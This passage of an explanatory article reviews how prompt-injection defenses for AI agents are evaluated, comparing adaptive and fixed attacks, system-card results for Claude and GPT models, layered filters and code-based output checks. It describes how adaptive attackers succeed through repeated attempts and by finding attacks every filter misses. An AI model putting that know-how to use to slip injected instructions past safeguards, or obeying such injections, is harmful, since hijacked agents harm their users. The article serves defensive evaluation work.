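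These results are promising, and the team followed earlier advice to report false alarms. In one test with a web agent, WARD wrongly flagged about 0.25% of harmless pages, while an earlier guard flagged 13%. But Cao and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, and ten attempts is not many, especially since the attack success rate was still rising between five attempts and ten.

### What AI companies report

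AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in warning that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security," and reports adaptive tests as well as a fixed one. The table shows the adaptive results for Opus 5 in the mode where it reasons at length before answering.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
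|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The share of scenarios with at least one successful attack is closer to the worst case than the share of attempts that succeed. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, but they were spread over a third of the scenarios. Counting a scenario as safe only if every attempt fails follows the rule that the 2019 guide set for images.

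In the coding test, the attacker was weaker than the word "adaptive" suggests. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an attack tool from Gray Swan, a security company, that had been developed against earlier models in the same scenarios. Attacks prepared on a different model are usually weaker, so attacks prepared on Opus 5 itself could succeed more often. But Anthropic points out that real attackers can't normally practice on the exact scenario, and that repeated attempts may get them caught.

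The Decoder reported the browsing result under the hopeful title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, and ten attempts may be too few to find rare failures.

Results for an earlier model show how much the number of attempts matters. In a test with a graphical interface, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, as VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 card. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have passed 78.6% much sooner:

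$$1-(1-0.178)^{10} \approx 0.86.$$

So some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, and an average over attempts hides this.

OpenAI has reported less about adaptive attacks on some models. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection with a single score for resistance to known attacks, which was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. OpenAI's later *GPT‑Red* describes a more demanding approach, an automated attacker that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked and then ran new rounds of automated attacks.

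OpenAI says that training against GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 much more robust to prompt injection. The fixed test in Anthropic's card doesn't show a large improvement. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, and 20.8% on GPT-5.5. Both findings could be correct if the fixed test uses attacks unlike those GPT-Red found. Anthropic helped build that test and ran it on its competitor's models, so a result from an outside tester would be stronger evidence.

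### Where the tools came from

These tests don't appear to use GARD's software. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo and other benchmarks made for language models, and Cao and colleagues used PIArena and their own data. Singapore's government funded *WARD*. Anthropic's card mentions a benchmark called ART, which the company has stopped using, but this ART stands for Agent Red Teaming, not the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

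This is weak evidence against GARD's influence, because DARPA had asked for defenses of systems that process images, sound and video, not text. The methods in these papers have a visible source in the academic re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020, which Nasr and colleagues cite. Carlini and Tramèr both worked on the new study. Carlini also worked on all three earlier ones, and Tramèr worked on the 2020 one. Rando and colleagues do cite one GARD-funded work, the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, but they cite it on poisoning.

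### Cost and the case for fixed tests

Good adaptive tests are expensive, which gives developers a fair excuse for skipping them. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated attack sends a language model 256,000 queries to produce about 20 words of text. Contests with human attackers need prize money and hundreds of participants. Few university groups can afford such tests for every defense they propose.

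Attacks that take fewer resources are appearing. *AutoDojo* uses a language model to improve injections with only a small number of queries, and its developers ran it on ten defenses. Such an attack is as informative as a more demanding one when it succeeds, but less informative when it fails. Results from Nasr and colleagues' contest suggest this, since a single program had a 69% success rate where hundreds of people reached 100%, though the people also put in far more effort. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers at least spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, which takes little effort.

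Fixed tests are still useful for comparing models. The fixed test in Anthropic's card used 1,130 attacks on models from several companies, so its results could raise a question about GPT-5.6 that OpenAI's own account did not. A company can also rerun old attacks to check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness, as OpenAI did with Astra.

But fixed tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic dropped Agent Red Teaming because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases, and OpenAI also says the common tests are now too easy for its latest models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li offer a compromise that fixes 21 scenarios and the scoring but lets the attacker respond to what the defender has done. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a test limited to that turn could hardly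 have distinguished a strong defense from a weak one.

### Do defenses have to be perfect?

Many companies no longer expect any single defense to hold. They combine several, so that an attack has to get past all of them. For cyber abuse, OpenAI combines a model trained to refuse with filters, later checks for misuse, and action against the people responsible. In the browsing test, Anthropic used one filter on what Opus 5 read and another on what it tried to do.

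Layering defenses helps less when the layers miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that every layer misses, and Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their adaptive attacks. They still consider filters useful against less skilled attackers.

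Rando and colleagues object that layered systems are harder for outsiders to study, especially when companies keep the details secret. They also distinguish between making attacks fail more often on average and making the worst case safe, and see little progress on the worst case. Anthropic's figures suggest some progress on both. With extended reasoning and no safeguards, attacks in its coding test succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, and in 13 against Opus 5. In a post on these results, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but blocking it in specific cases is getting much better.

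Whether a low failure rate is good enough depends on how many agents the attack can reach. If an injection on a popular web page works once in 1,000 tries and 100,000 agents read the page, it will take over about 100 of them.

A more promising kind of layer uses ordinary program code, which can refuse to send a file to an unknown address whatever the model outputs. *AutoDojo* found that some defenses of this general kind protected against its adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check of the model's answers in ordinary code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits this task because a program can search for a secret it already has, but it can't search in the same way for every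 harmful answer.

Researchers have not yet settled how well controls outside the model withstand a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a common procedure for testing this, in which the attacker knows the exact rules the controls enforce. The procedure also measures how much useful work the agent still does and how often it has to ask the user for permission. The paper warns that the field is "repeating its mistake" if these controls fail as earlier defenses did.
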